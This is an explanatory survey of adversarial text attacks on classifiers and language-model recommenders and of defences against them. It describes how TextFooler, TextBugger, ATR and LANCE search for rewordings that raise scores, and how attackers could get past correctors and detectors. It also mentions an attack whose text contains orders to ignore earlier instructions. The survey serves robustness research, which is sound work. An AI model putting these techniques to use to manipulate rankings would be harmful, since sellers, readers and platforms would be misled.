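# Regularisation and varied training data as defences against manipulated text

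## Why small changes of wording move a classifier, and how two defences are meant to help

A text classifier is a program that sorts writing into categories, such as spam or not spam, favourable or hostile reviews, and genuine or fabricated news. Engineers build one by giving a model many labelled examples and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Changing a single word can reverse the classifier's output. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a sentiment classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" 100% negative.

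Adversarial text manipulation means editing a text so that a model's output changes while a human reader would see the same meaning. Spammers, sellers and propagandists have reasons to try it. Researchers often propose regularisation and data diversity as remedies. Regularisation is any addition to training that favours simpler, smoother or less confident models over the one that fits the data most closely. Data diversity is the variety of wordings, styles and sources in the training text, as distinct from its quantity. A few lines of arithmetic show why each remedy might work and where it could fail.

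### From words to a decision

Software first splits a text into words or pieces of words and looks up a list of numbers for each, called a word vector or embedding. The model combines these vectors into one number, the score. If the score is above some threshold, the text counts as positive, and if it is below, as negative. Many classifiers also convert the score into a probability between 0 and 1, which changes the scale but keeps texts in the same order.

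A recommender fits the same description, except that it scores pairs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, write such a system as a function that takes a user's history and the title of a candidate item and returns a predicted preference. Two of the systems they study, TALLRec and CoLLM, are plainly classifiers, because they answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a user would enjoy a product. Another, RecFormer, ranks the whole catalogue, and an item gets exposure if it lands in a user's top 50, so the threshold is in effect the score of the item in fiftieth place. That score differs from user to user, so a seller who rewords a title needs an edit that works for many users. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) extends the idea to search engines' retrieval models and to the reward models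 that grade AI outputs, and treats an attack on any of them as an edit that raises a score without good reason.

An edit changes a classifier's decision when it moves the score past the decision threshold. Whether it does depends on the model's sensitivity, which is how far the score moves when the input changes a little, and on the margin, which is the distance between the original score and the threshold.

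### Two words, two weights

The simplest scorer is linear, meaning it gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up. Suppose the threshold is 1.0, the word "good" adds 0.3, the word "amazing" adds 1.5, and the other words in a short review add 0.5 between them. The review scores 0.8 with "good" and fails, but replacing "good" with "amazing" raises the score to 2.0, so it passes. The swap adds 1.2 to the score, six times the 0.2 needed to reach the threshold.

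Giving the two words more similar weights helps prevent the flip. Shrinking every weight does not help if the threshold shrinks in proportion. If training halves the weights and the threshold, the review's score goes from 0.4 to 1.0 against a threshold of 0.5, and the decision still flips because the margin has halved along with the sensitivity.

| Weights for "good" and "amazing" | Score with "good" | Score with "amazing" | Threshold | Does the decision flip? |
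|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 1.50 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 0.15 and 0.75 (everything halved) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.40 and 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | No |

In the last row, the original review's margin shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, but the review is safer because the swap now moves the score by only 0.05.

None of this makes penalties on weight size pointless. For support vector machines, a classic family of linear classifiers, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that training with such a penalty is exactly equivalent to training against disturbed inputs. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) writes out the two equivalent problems:

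$$\min_{w,b}\; \lambda\|w\| + \sum_{m}\big[1 - y_m(w^{\top}x_m - b)\big]_+$$

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_m\|\delta_m\|^{*}\le\lambda}\;\sum_{m}\big[1 - y_m(w^{\top}(x_m-\delta_m) - b)\big]_+$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is the threshold, $x_m$ is a training text in numerical form, $y_m$ is its label (+1 or −1) and $\delta_m$ is the disturbance. The bracket with a plus sign counts only positive values, so a text adds nothing to the loss once its score clears the threshold by at least 1 on the correct side. This required distance fixes the scale of the weights. Halving the weights and threshold carried no penalty in the toy example, but here it brings texts back within the required distance and raises the loss. Training keeps large weights only where they reduce the loss overall.

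However, the guarantee covers small shifts in any direction, with a budget $\lambda$ for the whole training set, and does not distinguish synonyms from other words. In a scorer that counts words, replacing "good" with "amazing" lowers one count by one and raises another by one. Replacing "good" with "dreadful" changes the input by the same amount. Training needs some information about which words have similar meanings to make a model stable under the first swap and responsive to the second.

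### Two ways to bring the words together

A consistency penalty supplies that information directly. It is a training term that grows when a model scores two versions of the same text differently. Suppose 21 training reviews contain "good" and on average imply a weight of 0.3, while only two contain "amazing", both of them glowing, and imply 1.5. Write $a$ for the weight of "good" and $b$ for that of "amazing", hold the other weights fixed, and let training minimise squared error plus a penalty on the gap:

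$$21(a-0.3)^2 + 2(b-1.5)^2 + 42(b-a)^2$$

At the minimum, the pull of the data on each word's weight balances the pull of the penalty: $21(a-0.3) = 42(b-a)$ and $2(1.5-b) = 42(b-a)$. The solution is $a = 0.40$ and $b = 0.45$. Nearly all the change is in the weight for "amazing", because only two reviews contain that word.

Changing the training data can have the same effect without a penalty. Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples, with labels kept or changed by a known rule. If we copy 14 of the "good" reviews with "amazing" in place of "good" and keep the labels, the average for "amazing" falls to (2 × 1.5 + 14 × 0.3) / 16 = 0.45. Copying the two "amazing" reviews with "good" in place of "amazing" raises the average for "good" to (21 × 0.3 + 2 × 1.5) / 23, or about 0.40. Naturally varied text would have the same effect if writers used both words in the same kinds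 of review.

Both remedies also have limits. If the two words had been equally common, either remedy would have pulled both weights towards 0.9, and both versions of the review would have passed with about 1.4. Swapping the words would no longer flip the decision, but the original review would get a different verdict, so consistent verdicts are not necessarily correct. A third word, say "superb" with a weight of 1.2, would still flip the decision if neither the penalty nor the data covered it. Small gaps also add up, so three further swaps elsewhere in the review, each worth 0.05, would raise its score from 0.90 with "good" to 1.05.

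Both defences have been used in working classifiers. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) compares two ways to treat models whose scores shift when a text names one group of people instead of another. One adds swapped copies to the training data. The other adds a penalty called counterfactual logit pairing, the average of $|g(x) - g(x')|$, where $g$ is the raw score and $x'$ is a randomly chosen swapped copy of the text $x$. The penalty acts directly on the gap between the scores and needs no label for the copy, and a single setting controls its strength. Designers can also leave out pairs whose correct answers differ, and the same precaution applies to synonyms. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), by Jin, Jin and colleagues, gives an example from textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows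 from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not.

### How an attacker finds the word

An attacker does not need to know the model's weights. Morris and colleagues divide automated attacks into four parts. A goal function defines success, such as any wrong label. Constraints determine which edits still count as the same text, for instance by requiring the same part of speech or a minimum similarity of meaning. A transformation generates candidates, such as synonyms or look-alike characters. A search method selects which candidates to try on the model and which to keep. The process repeats until the attack reaches its goal or runs out of options.

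A sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has about 60 million versions, so an attack needs a way to search through them. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) uses "search space" for the edited texts that the transformation can produce and the constraints allow. Any claim that a classifier is robust is relative to such a space.

TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, replaces whole words and needs only the model's predictions and confidence scores. It deletes each word in turn and records how the confidence changes. Against the toy scorer, deleting "good" drops the total from 0.8 to 0.5, so the attacker learns that the word's weight is 0.3. Starting with the most influential word, TextFooler then collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence too much, as measured by a separate language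 model. It tries the rest. If any candidate flips the decision, it keeps the one closest in meaning to the original; otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) mixes word swaps with typing errors. For each important word, the attack tries five edits and keeps the most damaging one: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a similar-looking or neighbouring character, and replacing the word with a close neighbour in meaning. Bringing the weights of synonyms together does not defend against the typos, because a model with a fixed dictionary has no entry for "folish". The software assigns it the vector for unknown words, and the contribution of "foolish" is lost.

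Both attacks are old for the field but remain standard tests. Wang and Lin (2025) use them to compare defences in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, and acknowledge that the TextAttack library, which supplies the code, includes only attacks from before 2021. *RTD-Guard* (2026) still includes TextFooler among its four word-level tests. A defence that does well on these benchmarks can therefore resist public attacks of known design, but it may still fail against a determined opponent.

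The edits do not always preserve meaning either. When Jin and colleagues had people label a mix of original and altered texts, the labels for the two versions agreed in 92% of cases for film reviews and 85% for entailment. Some of the remaining cases were plain errors, such as changing "shows the ransom money" to "testify the ransom money". Some of the recorded successes therefore do not meet the definition of adversarial text manipulation given above.

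### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered test texts. Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts still classified correctly after an attack has tried to alter each one. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Query count is the average number of times the attack must query the model to succeed.

In Wang and Lin's tests, an undefended model called BGE-M3 had a clean accuracy of 93.36% on short film reviews. TextFooler cut this to 6.59%, a drop of 86.77 percentage points. Dividing the drop by the clean accuracy gives the attack's success rate, 92.94%. TextFooler used about 91 queries per success. TextBugger reduced the same model's accuracy to 38.00%.

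None of these figures is reliable on its own. A classifier that answered "positive" to everything would have an attack success rate of zero and, on a balanced test, an accuracy under attack of 50%, far above BGE-M3's. Query counts rise with text length whatever the defence. Against the language model BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on 20-word film reviews and 1,134 on reviews of about 215 words. A high query count, or even a high accuracy under attack, can also mean that the search could not use the confidence scores to find the vulnerable words, even though those words were still there. This problem recurs with defences that lower a model's confidence.

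### Random noise, unfamiliar text and deliberate search

Robustness can refer to coping with random noise, unfamiliar data or an attack, and a defence that works in one of these situations may fail in another. Random noise means changes that nobody chose for their effect. Unfamiliar data is unmanipulated text unlike the training text, such as kitchenware reviews given to a classifier trained on film reviews. In an attack, someone chooses each change by its effect on the model.

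Random word changes fool classifiers far less often than changes chosen by a search. Li and colleagues changed 10% of the words in each review at random and fooled their classifiers between 0.8% and 2.7% of the time. With access to the models' internals, their search succeeded between 80.2% and 95.2% of the time, usually with fewer changes. The linear model was the easiest to fool, so the toy scorer is a fair example. In a subtler control, Jin and colleagues picked the words at random but let the attack choose the most damaging synonym for each. BERT then kept 68.3% accuracy on film reviews, against 11.5% under the full attack, so much of TextFooler's effect evidently comes from choosing which words to change.

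A linear classifier's score changes fastest when the input shifts in the direction of the weights, and in a space of many dimensions a random shift is almost perpendicular to that direction. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), to change the classifier's decision, random noise has to be larger than the worst-case shift by a factor of about the square root of the number of dimensions. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives an example with 2,500 dimensions in which the factor is at least 15. An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a shift only about ten times as large as the worst-case shift, however many dimensions there are.

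*Evasion Attacks* (2026) tests text classifiers with a fixed set of surface changes and states that this is not a full automated attack. Such a test can show that a classifier is fragile, but passing it is weak evidence that the classifier would withstand an attacker.

Unfamiliar text and deliberate attacks do overlap, which is the main reason to hope that varied training data will help. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020) compared the words that attacks removed with the words they put in. Across datasets and attacks, the replacements were consistently rarer in the training text, even excluding words that never occurred there. "Amazing", with its two reviews, is an exaggerated example of this pattern. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found the same tendency, with "annoying" replaced by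 "galling", for example. The gap in frequency was smallest when people wrote the substitutions themselves, and it appeared in both failed and successful attempts. Rarity alone therefore does not make a substitution work, and training on more examples of rare words might remove only part of the weakness.

### The hypothesis

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) gave an early and blunt statement of the idea behind both defences in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*. Writing about image classification, they attributed adversarial examples to growth in model capacity (the complexity of the patterns a model can fit) without a matching increase in regularisation, while common datasets grew no larger or more diverse. On this account, training examples cover only a tiny part of the range of possible inputs, and an overconfident model gives arbitrary answers in the parts they don't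 cover.

They favoured strong regularisation and argued against relying on data augmentation, including adversarial training, which means training on examples altered to make the model fail, because an attacker can choose a different attack. As evidence, they tested a leading model that its makers had trained on attacked images of handwritten digits. When they added the same brightness to every pixel of the test images, the model performed worse than an undefended one, though the test included shifts beyond the range its makers had claimed to cover.

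The paper's evidence for regularisation is mixed. A small network with a heavy weight penalty kept 72% of its clean accuracy under a strong attack on colour photographs. But that clean accuracy was only 56%, and the network had also been trained on attacked images. On the much larger ImageNet collection, networks that stored their numbers at low precision, which the paper treats as a form of regularisation, still misclassified more than 96% of attacked images. The claim about diversity was based on a reading of the field's history, as no experiment compared a narrow training set with a varied one.

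Language models now learn from large amounts of varied text before anyone trains them for a particular task. BERT, an early example, kept 11.5% accuracy on film reviews under the TextFooler attack, while two older types of network without this pretraining kept about 3%. Pretraining may have helped a little, but BERT was also more accurate before the attack, and 11.5% is too low to count as protection.

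For text, the hypothesis is that regularisation, varied training text or both will markedly raise a model's accuracy under attack while reducing its clean accuracy only slightly. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, which is designed or retrained against the defended model itself, and preferably also a held-out attack, of a kind the defender excluded from training. Replaying old adversarial texts is much too lenient a test. For example, the repaired toy scorer resists "amazing", but a new search would immediately find "superb".

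## How rewording a title moves a recommender

Recommenders learn about items from users' behaviour and from the text that the seller or publisher supplies. To learn from behaviour, the system gives each item an identity number with a vector attached, and training adjusts the vector until it reflects who bought or clicked on the item. A seller can manipulate the text just by editing a title, whereas manipulating the behaviour requires creating fake accounts that rate the item highly, a practice known as shilling.

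Platforms accept this risk because titles help them recommend new items, which have no buyers yet and whose identity numbers therefore carry no information. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems* (Oh, Verma and Kumar, 2024) writes a recommender's score as a function of three vectors, one for the user, one for the item's identity and one for its text. The more the score depends on the text vector, the more a seller can change it by rewording the title. News is an extreme case because most of the articles that a news recommender has to rank never appeared in its training data, so it has to go by their content (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *LANCE*).

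### Four recommenders and a few changed words

Zhang and colleagues measured what a seller could gain by rewording titles in four recommenders built on language models. RecFormer and TALLRec use only titles, P5 also uses the user's identity number, and CoLLM adds learned vectors for both the user and the item. The data came from Amazon reviews of sports, beauty and toy products. In each category, the researchers randomly picked 10% of items as targets and changed only their titles. They did not alter the trained models.

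They used four automated attacks. TextFooler and BertAttack replace words, DeepWordBug introduces typos, and PuncAttack inserts punctuation. They used the usual search loop, but aimed for a higher average score across users instead of a wrong label.

For RecFormer, Zhang and colleagues measured each item's exposure rate:

$$\text{exposure}_i=\frac{\text{number of users with item } i \text{ in their top 50}}{\text{number of users}}$$

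On the sports data, TextFooler changed an average of 3.4 words per title and raised the targets' average exposure from 0.00282 to 0.01547, a gain of 448%. The other three attacks raised exposure by between 303% and 427%. P5, TALLRec and CoLLM could not rank a full catalogue, so the measure for them was the average predicted probability that a user would interact with the item.

| Recommender | Measure | Sports | Beauty | Toys |
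|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecFormer | Exposure rate | 0.28% → 1.55% | 0.46% → 2.84% | 0.44% → 2.23% |
| P5 | Predicted probability | 35.1% → 42.8% | 8.2% → 25.0% | 26.1% → 52.5% |
| TALLRec | Predicted probability | 4.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 17.2% | 55.5% → 71.0% |
| CoLLM | Predicted probability | 57.8% → 65.6% | 22.5% → 38.7% | 38.4% → 57.6% |

*Effect of TextFooler on the target items, before and after the change of title.*

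Every system moved in the seller's favour. The identity vectors gave CoLLM no visible protection, since its probabilities rose by more percentage points than TALLRec's in all three categories. The comparison is rough, though, because the search counted an attack as successful and stopped once the average had risen by 15 points for these two systems or 30 points for P5. A higher probability also doesn't guarantee exposure, because the item can still rank below those that fill the user's list.

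### Large multiples of small numbers

The 448% gain starts from a very low base. Each user's list has 50 places and the sports catalogue has 18,357 items, so an average item appears in 50/18,357 of the lists, or 0.27%. The targets were a random sample and started close to that figure. With 35,598 users, TextFooler took the average target from about 100 people's lists to about 550. That would help a seller, but more than 98% of users would still never see the item. Because the number of places is fixed, each gain also displaces other sellers' items, and if every seller reworded titles this way, average exposure would still be 0.27%.

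The goal of the search on RecFormer was to raise each item's exposure by 5 percentage points, but the average gain on the sports data was about 1.3 points, so most titles must have fallen short. Popular items gained more than unpopular ones. Zhang and colleagues found that TextFooler raised exposure by 0.8 percentage points for the 150 most popular sports items and by 0.5 for the 150 least popular.

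The platform would have trouble noticing this from its usual statistics. NDCG@10 measures ranking quality from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing the items a user chose near the top of a list of ten. On the sports data, it was 0.00780 both before and after TextFooler's changes. This is partly because RecFormer, used without training on this catalogue, ranked items very poorly to begin with. But a version with better rankings also lost little, falling from 0.01252 to 0.01228.

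Fake accounts were less effective than reworded titles and easier to spot. On the toys data, adding 1,000 of them raised the targets' exposure only from 0.00422 to 0.00481 and cut ranking quality (NDCG@10) from 0.03672 to 0.03403. Rewording titles with TextFooler gave the targets an exposure of 0.01725 on the same kind of model.

The main practical obstacle is getting feedback from the recommender. TextFooler needed about 88 queries per sports title, and Zhang and colleagues scored each candidate title by averaging over a random 10% of users. If a query means one such average, a single title required more than 300,000 personal recommendations. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial recommender repeatedly would be difficult.

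### Praise does not work, and meaning does not always survive

When Zhang and colleagues appended randomly chosen words of praise, such as "excellent" and "perfect", to the titles, RecFormer's exposure rates fell by 14% on sports and 15% on beauty and did not change on toys. Asking a language model to make the titles more attractive did somewhat better, with gains of 4%, 27% and 25%. Neither method used feedback from the recommender. The large gains came only when a search could try many wordings and keep the ones that scored well.

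Those wordings can be strange. TextFooler turned "Little People Surprise Sounds Fun Park" into "Little Inhabitants Surprise Sounds Fun Park", and the toy's exposure rose from 1.1% to 7.0%. A "Smart Tablet" for children became a "Canny Table", and its exposure rose from 0.8% to 7.7%. The first edit destroys a brand name and the second names a different product, so neither is adversarial text manipulation in the strict sense. Zhang and colleagues judged the titles by automatic measures of similarity and fluency, which evidently did not exclude such cases. Some of the measured vulnerability therefore comes from edits that shoppers would notice or that would mislead them about the product.

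### Why the fine-tuned model resisted better

RecFormer is already trained and can rank an unfamiliar catalogue without further training, which is known as zero-shot use. Zhang and colleagues also tested versions that they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on each category's purchase records. With fine-tuning, TextFooler's gain in exposure fell from 448% to 312% on sports, from 520% to 337% on beauty and from 409% to 303% on toys, and the attack needed slightly more queries in each category. On toys, however, PuncAttack and BertAttack did about as well against the fine-tuned model as against the zero-shot one.

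This is weak evidence about the two remedies. It suggests that broad pretraining is not enough, since the zero-shot model had it and was easier to manipulate than the fine-tuned one. But nobody compared a model pretrained on varied text with one pretrained on narrow text, which a test of data diversity would need. Fine-tuning fits the model more closely to one category but adds no penalty for sensitivity, so it isn't regularisation. Neither model was trained to score reworded titles alike, as PACT trains models to do for news headlines.

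One plausible explanation is that purchase records teach the model which words matter to buyers in that category, so an irrelevant swap moves the score less. Another is that better training widens the margins between items' scores. Zhang and colleagues measured neither. The fine-tuned model was still easy to manipulate. On MIND, a collection of news articles and clicks from Microsoft News, TextFooler raised the exposure of articles in a fine-tuned RecFormer from 0.72% to 4.56%, a larger relative gain than on any of the shopping data.

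### Correcting titles before the model reads them

Zhang and colleagues tried one defence that leaves the recommender unchanged. They asked a language model to correct spelling, grammar and word substitutions in each altered title, then gave the corrected title to RecFormer.

| Attack on the sports titles | Exposure after attack | Exposure after correction | Share of the attack's gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
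| DeepWordBug (typos) | 0.01488 | 0.00349 | 94% |
| PuncAttack (punctuation) | 0.01138 | 0.00399 | 86% |
| BertAttack (word swaps) | 0.01371 | 0.01065 | 28% |
| TextFooler (word swaps) | 0.01547 | 0.01510 | 3% |

The gap arises because a misspelt word has an obvious correct form, and restoring it recovers the original title exactly. "Inhabitants" is already a correct word, and nothing in the title shows that it replaced "People". The corrector changed the "Canny Table" to a "Canine Table", which kept nearly all of the extra exposure. The defence did a little better against TextFooler on the other data, removing about 35% of the gain on beauty and 20% on toys.

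Even the success against typos comes from a lenient test. The attacks searched for titles that fooled RecFormer alone, and the correction came afterwards. An adaptive attack would run the corrector during its search and keep only edits that the corrector doesn't undo. The corrector already leaves word swaps in place, so an attacker who knew of the defence could use them instead of typos.

### Rewriters that learn what ranks well

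TextFooler starts a new search for every title. An attacker can instead train a language model to write text that ranks well and then use it on any item. Oh and colleagues built such a rewriter, ATR, for product descriptions. It is trained both to write fluent text in the style of the catalogue and to lift the target items above each user's current favourite.

How well ATR works depends on how much access the attacker has to the recommender. With full access, which in practice only the platform has, the rewriter can follow the model's gradients, the directions in which small changes raise the score fastest. An outsider must first build an imitation of the recommender. Oh and colleagues assume that the outsider knows the recommender's type and can run thousands of fake accounts to collect its responses.

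ATR was tested on four systems, with a random 1% of items as targets. The figures below are average ranks on Amazon books, where a lower number is better for the seller.

| Recommender | Original text | ATR with full access | ATR with an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 366.0 | 385.0 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 394.8 | 456.5 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 497.1 | 529.2 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 514.7 | 540.1 |

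On HybridMF, target books' share of the top-20 places rose from 11% to 56%. These numbers are not comparable with Zhang and colleagues' exposure rates. The targets made up 1% of the catalogue but started with 11% of the places, so each test almost certainly ranked them against a much smaller pool of books than the full catalogue.

FDSA and AMR resisted the attack best. FDSA relies heavily on identity vectors, so changing the text has less effect on it. AMR applies adversarial training to the text vectors, and target books took no more of its top-20 places after the attack than before. Oh and colleagues suggest that this training explains AMR's resistance, but that is only a guess, because the four systems differ in many other ways and the comparison lacks a version of AMR without the adversarial training. Oh and colleagues also propose training recommenders on ATR's own rewrites, but they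 did not test the idea.

ATR inserted phrases such as "best romance books", so praise can work after all when training selects it for its effect on the ranking. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites contained invented details, but argue that this matters less to an attacker. Invented details still matter when judging a defence, because a platform may already have rules against false descriptions.

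LANCE is a later method for rewriting news. A large language model first produces many versions of 3,000 articles in different styles, moods and voices. The attacker sees how the recommender ranks each version and uses the successes and failures to train a smaller model, which then rewrites new articles without further feedback. The attacker needs no access to the recommender's internals, but needs its rankings for thousands of articles.

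Zhao and colleagues tested LANCE on three news recommenders, NAML, NRMS and LSTUR. It improved the average rank of 300 target articles from 21,001 to 18,125 on NAML, from 20,970 to 18,677 on NRMS and from 20,811 to 19,375 on LSTUR. A reader who looks at 50 headlines will not notice a move from place 21,001 to 18,125, so the targets' share of top-50 places is more informative. That share rose from 0.58% to 1.59% on NAML and from 0.22% to 0.84% on NRMS, but only from 0.07% to 0.16% on LSTUR.

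Negative and neutral rewrites succeeded more often than positive ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that bad news arouses curiosity and attracts clicks. The experiment involved no new clicks from readers, though, so any such preference must have come from the clicks in the training data.

Here too, it is doubtful that the rewrites kept the original meaning. The illustration in *LANCE* turns a study suggesting that moderate coffee drinking may benefit the heart into a discovery that coffee can save it. To check meaning, Zhao and colleagues asked a language model which of three texts was closest to the original: LANCE's rewrite, an ATR rewrite or a random article from the same category. The model chose LANCE's rewrite most often, but the closest of these three texts could still exaggerate the original.

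A rewriter trained on one of the three systems also worked on the other two, although less well. Training on NAML, for instance, improved the average rank on NRMS from 20,970 to 20,193. All three systems used the same language model, BERT, to process the articles. This fits an earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues that altered titles carried over between TALLRec and CoLLM, which both use the language model LLaMA, but not between either of them and RecFormer, which uses a different one. If the weakness lies in the shared language model, keeping the recommender secret offers limited protection.

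TextSimu (2025) needs even less access. Zhao and colleagues describe it as using a language model to rewrite an item so that it resembles items that are already popular. They tried the same idea on news by showing three language models popular articles from the target's category. The average rank got worse in all nine combinations of language model and recommender. They attribute this to how quickly popular topics change in news, so the result is weak evidence about shops, where popular products change more slowly.

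### When the attacker gets no feedback

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the least favourable result for attackers in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*. They assumed that the seller knows neither the recommender nor its prompt, the standing instructions given to its language model. They ran the same four attacks as Zhang and colleagues, targeting the five least popular items in each of three catalogues.

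Altering titles alone had very small and inconsistent effects. On Amazon beauty products, the targets appeared in 0.0317% of top-50 lists before the attacks, or about 13 of 40,226 users. Three of the four attacks lowered that share, to as little as 0.0159%, and the fourth left it about the same, at 0.0318%. On Steam, a games store, the share rose from 0.0843% to at most 0.1266%, or from roughly 25 users to 38. On Goodreads, a book review site, the targets went from appearing in no users' lists to appearing in at most four.

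Zhao, Wang and colleagues' own attack rewrites the titles more carefully and adds fake accounts equal to 2% of the user base. In the beauty catalogue, it got very obscure products into 0.0927% of the recommendation lists. An average item among the 54,542 in that catalogue would appear in 0.0917% of the lists, so the attack made the obscure products about as visible as ordinary ones.

This does not refute the fivefold gains on RecFormer, because the two experiments differ in important ways. Zhang and colleagues drew targets at random, while this experiment used the hardest items to promote, and popular items had gained more even in the earlier tests. The recommender here was also retrained on the altered titles, whereas RecFormer was given them only after training. Retraining can let a model connect a new title with the item's few recorded sales. No experiment changes these conditions one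 at a time, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the missing feedback. A seller who has an obscure product and cannot see the rankings should still expect little from a new title.

### Detecting altered text, or relying on it less

A platform can also look for manipulated text and remove it, but familiar detection methods do poorly. One method flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. In tests reported in *GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027), a detector of this kind caught only 2% of manipulated texts on Amazon data and 1% on Yelp business listings. LANCE's rewrites were more predictable than the original articles, so a filter for improbable text would be more likely to flag the originals.

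GuardAgent uses a language model that practises on pairs of genuine and manipulated texts. After a few mistakes, it revises a written list of warning signs, which it later uses alongside similar past examples. It caught 88% of manipulated texts on Amazon and wrongly flagged 3% of genuine ones. On Yelp, it caught 68% and wrongly flagged 1%. Word swaps were again the hardest to detect, because many substitutes look like normal variation in a title.

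Half of the test texts were manipulated, but a real catalogue would presumably contain a far smaller share. If 1% of titles were manipulated, the Amazon figures imply that about three in four alarms would be false. GuardAgent also detected every case of a held-out attack called DrunkAgent, but that attack was easy to detect because its text was full of exclamation marks and orders to ignore earlier instructions. Yang and colleagues did not test an attacker who searches for wordings that fool both the recommender and the detector.

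The alternative is to give the seller's text less influence. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied short videos, where creators choose the "packaging" (the cover image, title and hashtags). Searching for better packaging raised new videos by 32 percentile points among users with unrelated tastes. The same search restricted to random words raised them by 25.7 points, so most of the gain had nothing to do with meaning.

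Their tests also cast doubt on AMR's apparent robustness. AMR-style adversarial training cut the attack's gain from 29.2 points to 2.4, but it also lowered the recommender's NDCG@10 by 36%. It gave no protection when the attack used other keywords and fonts, gaining 18.9 points against AMR and 17.9 against the undefended system.

Wang and colleagues found that a model using only the footage ranks new videos better than one that also uses the packaging. The footage-only model placed 17% of the relevant new videos in each user's top 100, against 11% for the other model, but it did much worse on videos that already had viewers. Their system, Evidence-First Ranking, therefore scores new videos from the footage and lets the packaging change a score by at most a fixed amount, $\gamma$. Videos with a viewing history keep their usual ranking.

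The limit $\gamma$ caps how much a title can change a video's score. If a new video's score is more than $\gamma$ below the level it needs, no title can make up the difference, even one nobody has tried yet. On the one dataset Wang and colleagues used, the system cut the attack's gain by 81% and kept overall NDCG@10 within 4% of the undefended level.

Capping a title's influence on a recommender helps only if the recommender has other evidence that is harder to change than the title. Video footage meets that condition fairly well. But a news publisher writes both the headline and the article, so it could still reword the article.

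## Training a news recommender to score reworded headlines alike

A news recommender needs headlines as input, but its owner can train it to give different wordings of a headline the same score. *PACT* (Pooled Attack Consistency Training; Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to NAML, NRMS and LSTUR, the three recommenders that LANCE attacked. It combines regularisation with varied training data by applying a consistency penalty to the scores across a varied pool of reworded headlines. One experiment changes how diverse the rewrites are while keeping their number fixed, which separates the effect of diversity from that of quantity.

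### An earlier penalty with one kind of rewrite

The idea of penalising score gaps in a recommender came from work on a bias that arises without an attacker. In *Source Echo Chamber*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024) asked language models to rewrite Amazon product descriptions, without telling them to make the text more appealing, and put each copy in the catalogue beside its original. Most of the recommenders ranked the copies higher. For SASRec on health products, ranking quality (NDCG@5, measured over the top five places) was 0.476 when only the copies counted as correct answers and 0.327 when only the originals did. When the researchers simulated users who clicked on highly ranked items and repeatedly retrained the recommenders on those clicks, the preference for machine-written text grew with each round.

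Their defence, which Chen and colleagues call Source Bias, rewrites the training items and adds the size of each score gap to the training loss:

$$\sum\big|f(h,\tilde{x})-f(h,x)\big|$$

Here $f$ is the recommender's score, $h$ is the user's history, $x$ is the item the user chose next and $\tilde{x}$ is its rewritten copy. A second term does the same for rewritten histories and is meant to keep different users' histories distinguishable. The item term accounted for most of the reduction in sensitivity to rewriting. For a recommender called GRU4Rec, the average difference in ranking quality between originals and copies was 6% with both terms, 8% without the history term and 130% without the item term.

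Earlier remedies used a margin loss, which typically trains the recommender to score the original above the copy by a set amount. Zhou and colleagues report that repeated training with such a loss eventually made recommenders favour human-written text, reversing the earlier bias. The absolute gap between the two scores is smallest when they are equal, so minimising it does not push either score above the other.

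### Sixteen sources of rewrites

Source Bias trains on one kind of rewrite, but an attacker can choose both the language model and how to use it. Chen and colleagues therefore collected rewrites from 16 combinations of model and method.

| Number of sources | Language model | How it produces rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Qwen3.6-27B | Prompts for the styles of four publishers, such as CNN and The Sun, and for four tones, such as neutral and sensational |
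| 4 | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Prompts for positive, negative and neutral versions, and one for curiosity or suspense |
| 4 | Mistral Small 3.2 and Olmo 3 | Each model trained as a LANCE attacker and as an ATR attacker |

The last four differ from the others because LANCE and ATR, the rewriter built by Oh and colleagues, both learn from a recommender's responses.

A screening step checks that each rewrite keeps the original's names, events, quantities, dates and attributions. If a rewrite turned "may cut taxes" into "will cut taxes", the penalty would train the recommender to ignore a real difference. The software also removes duplicates, including rewrites that differ only after the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the recommenders read no further. Headlines with no acceptable rewrite stay in ordinary training without a penalty.

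### Sampling one rewrite per visit

The training examples come from records of what readers saw and clicked. Each example contains a user's reading history, one headline that the user clicked and up to four that the user passed over. Whenever a headline with a pool of rewrites comes up, the software draws one of the rewrites at random, all with equal probability, and the recommender scores it for the same user. The penalty for the pair is

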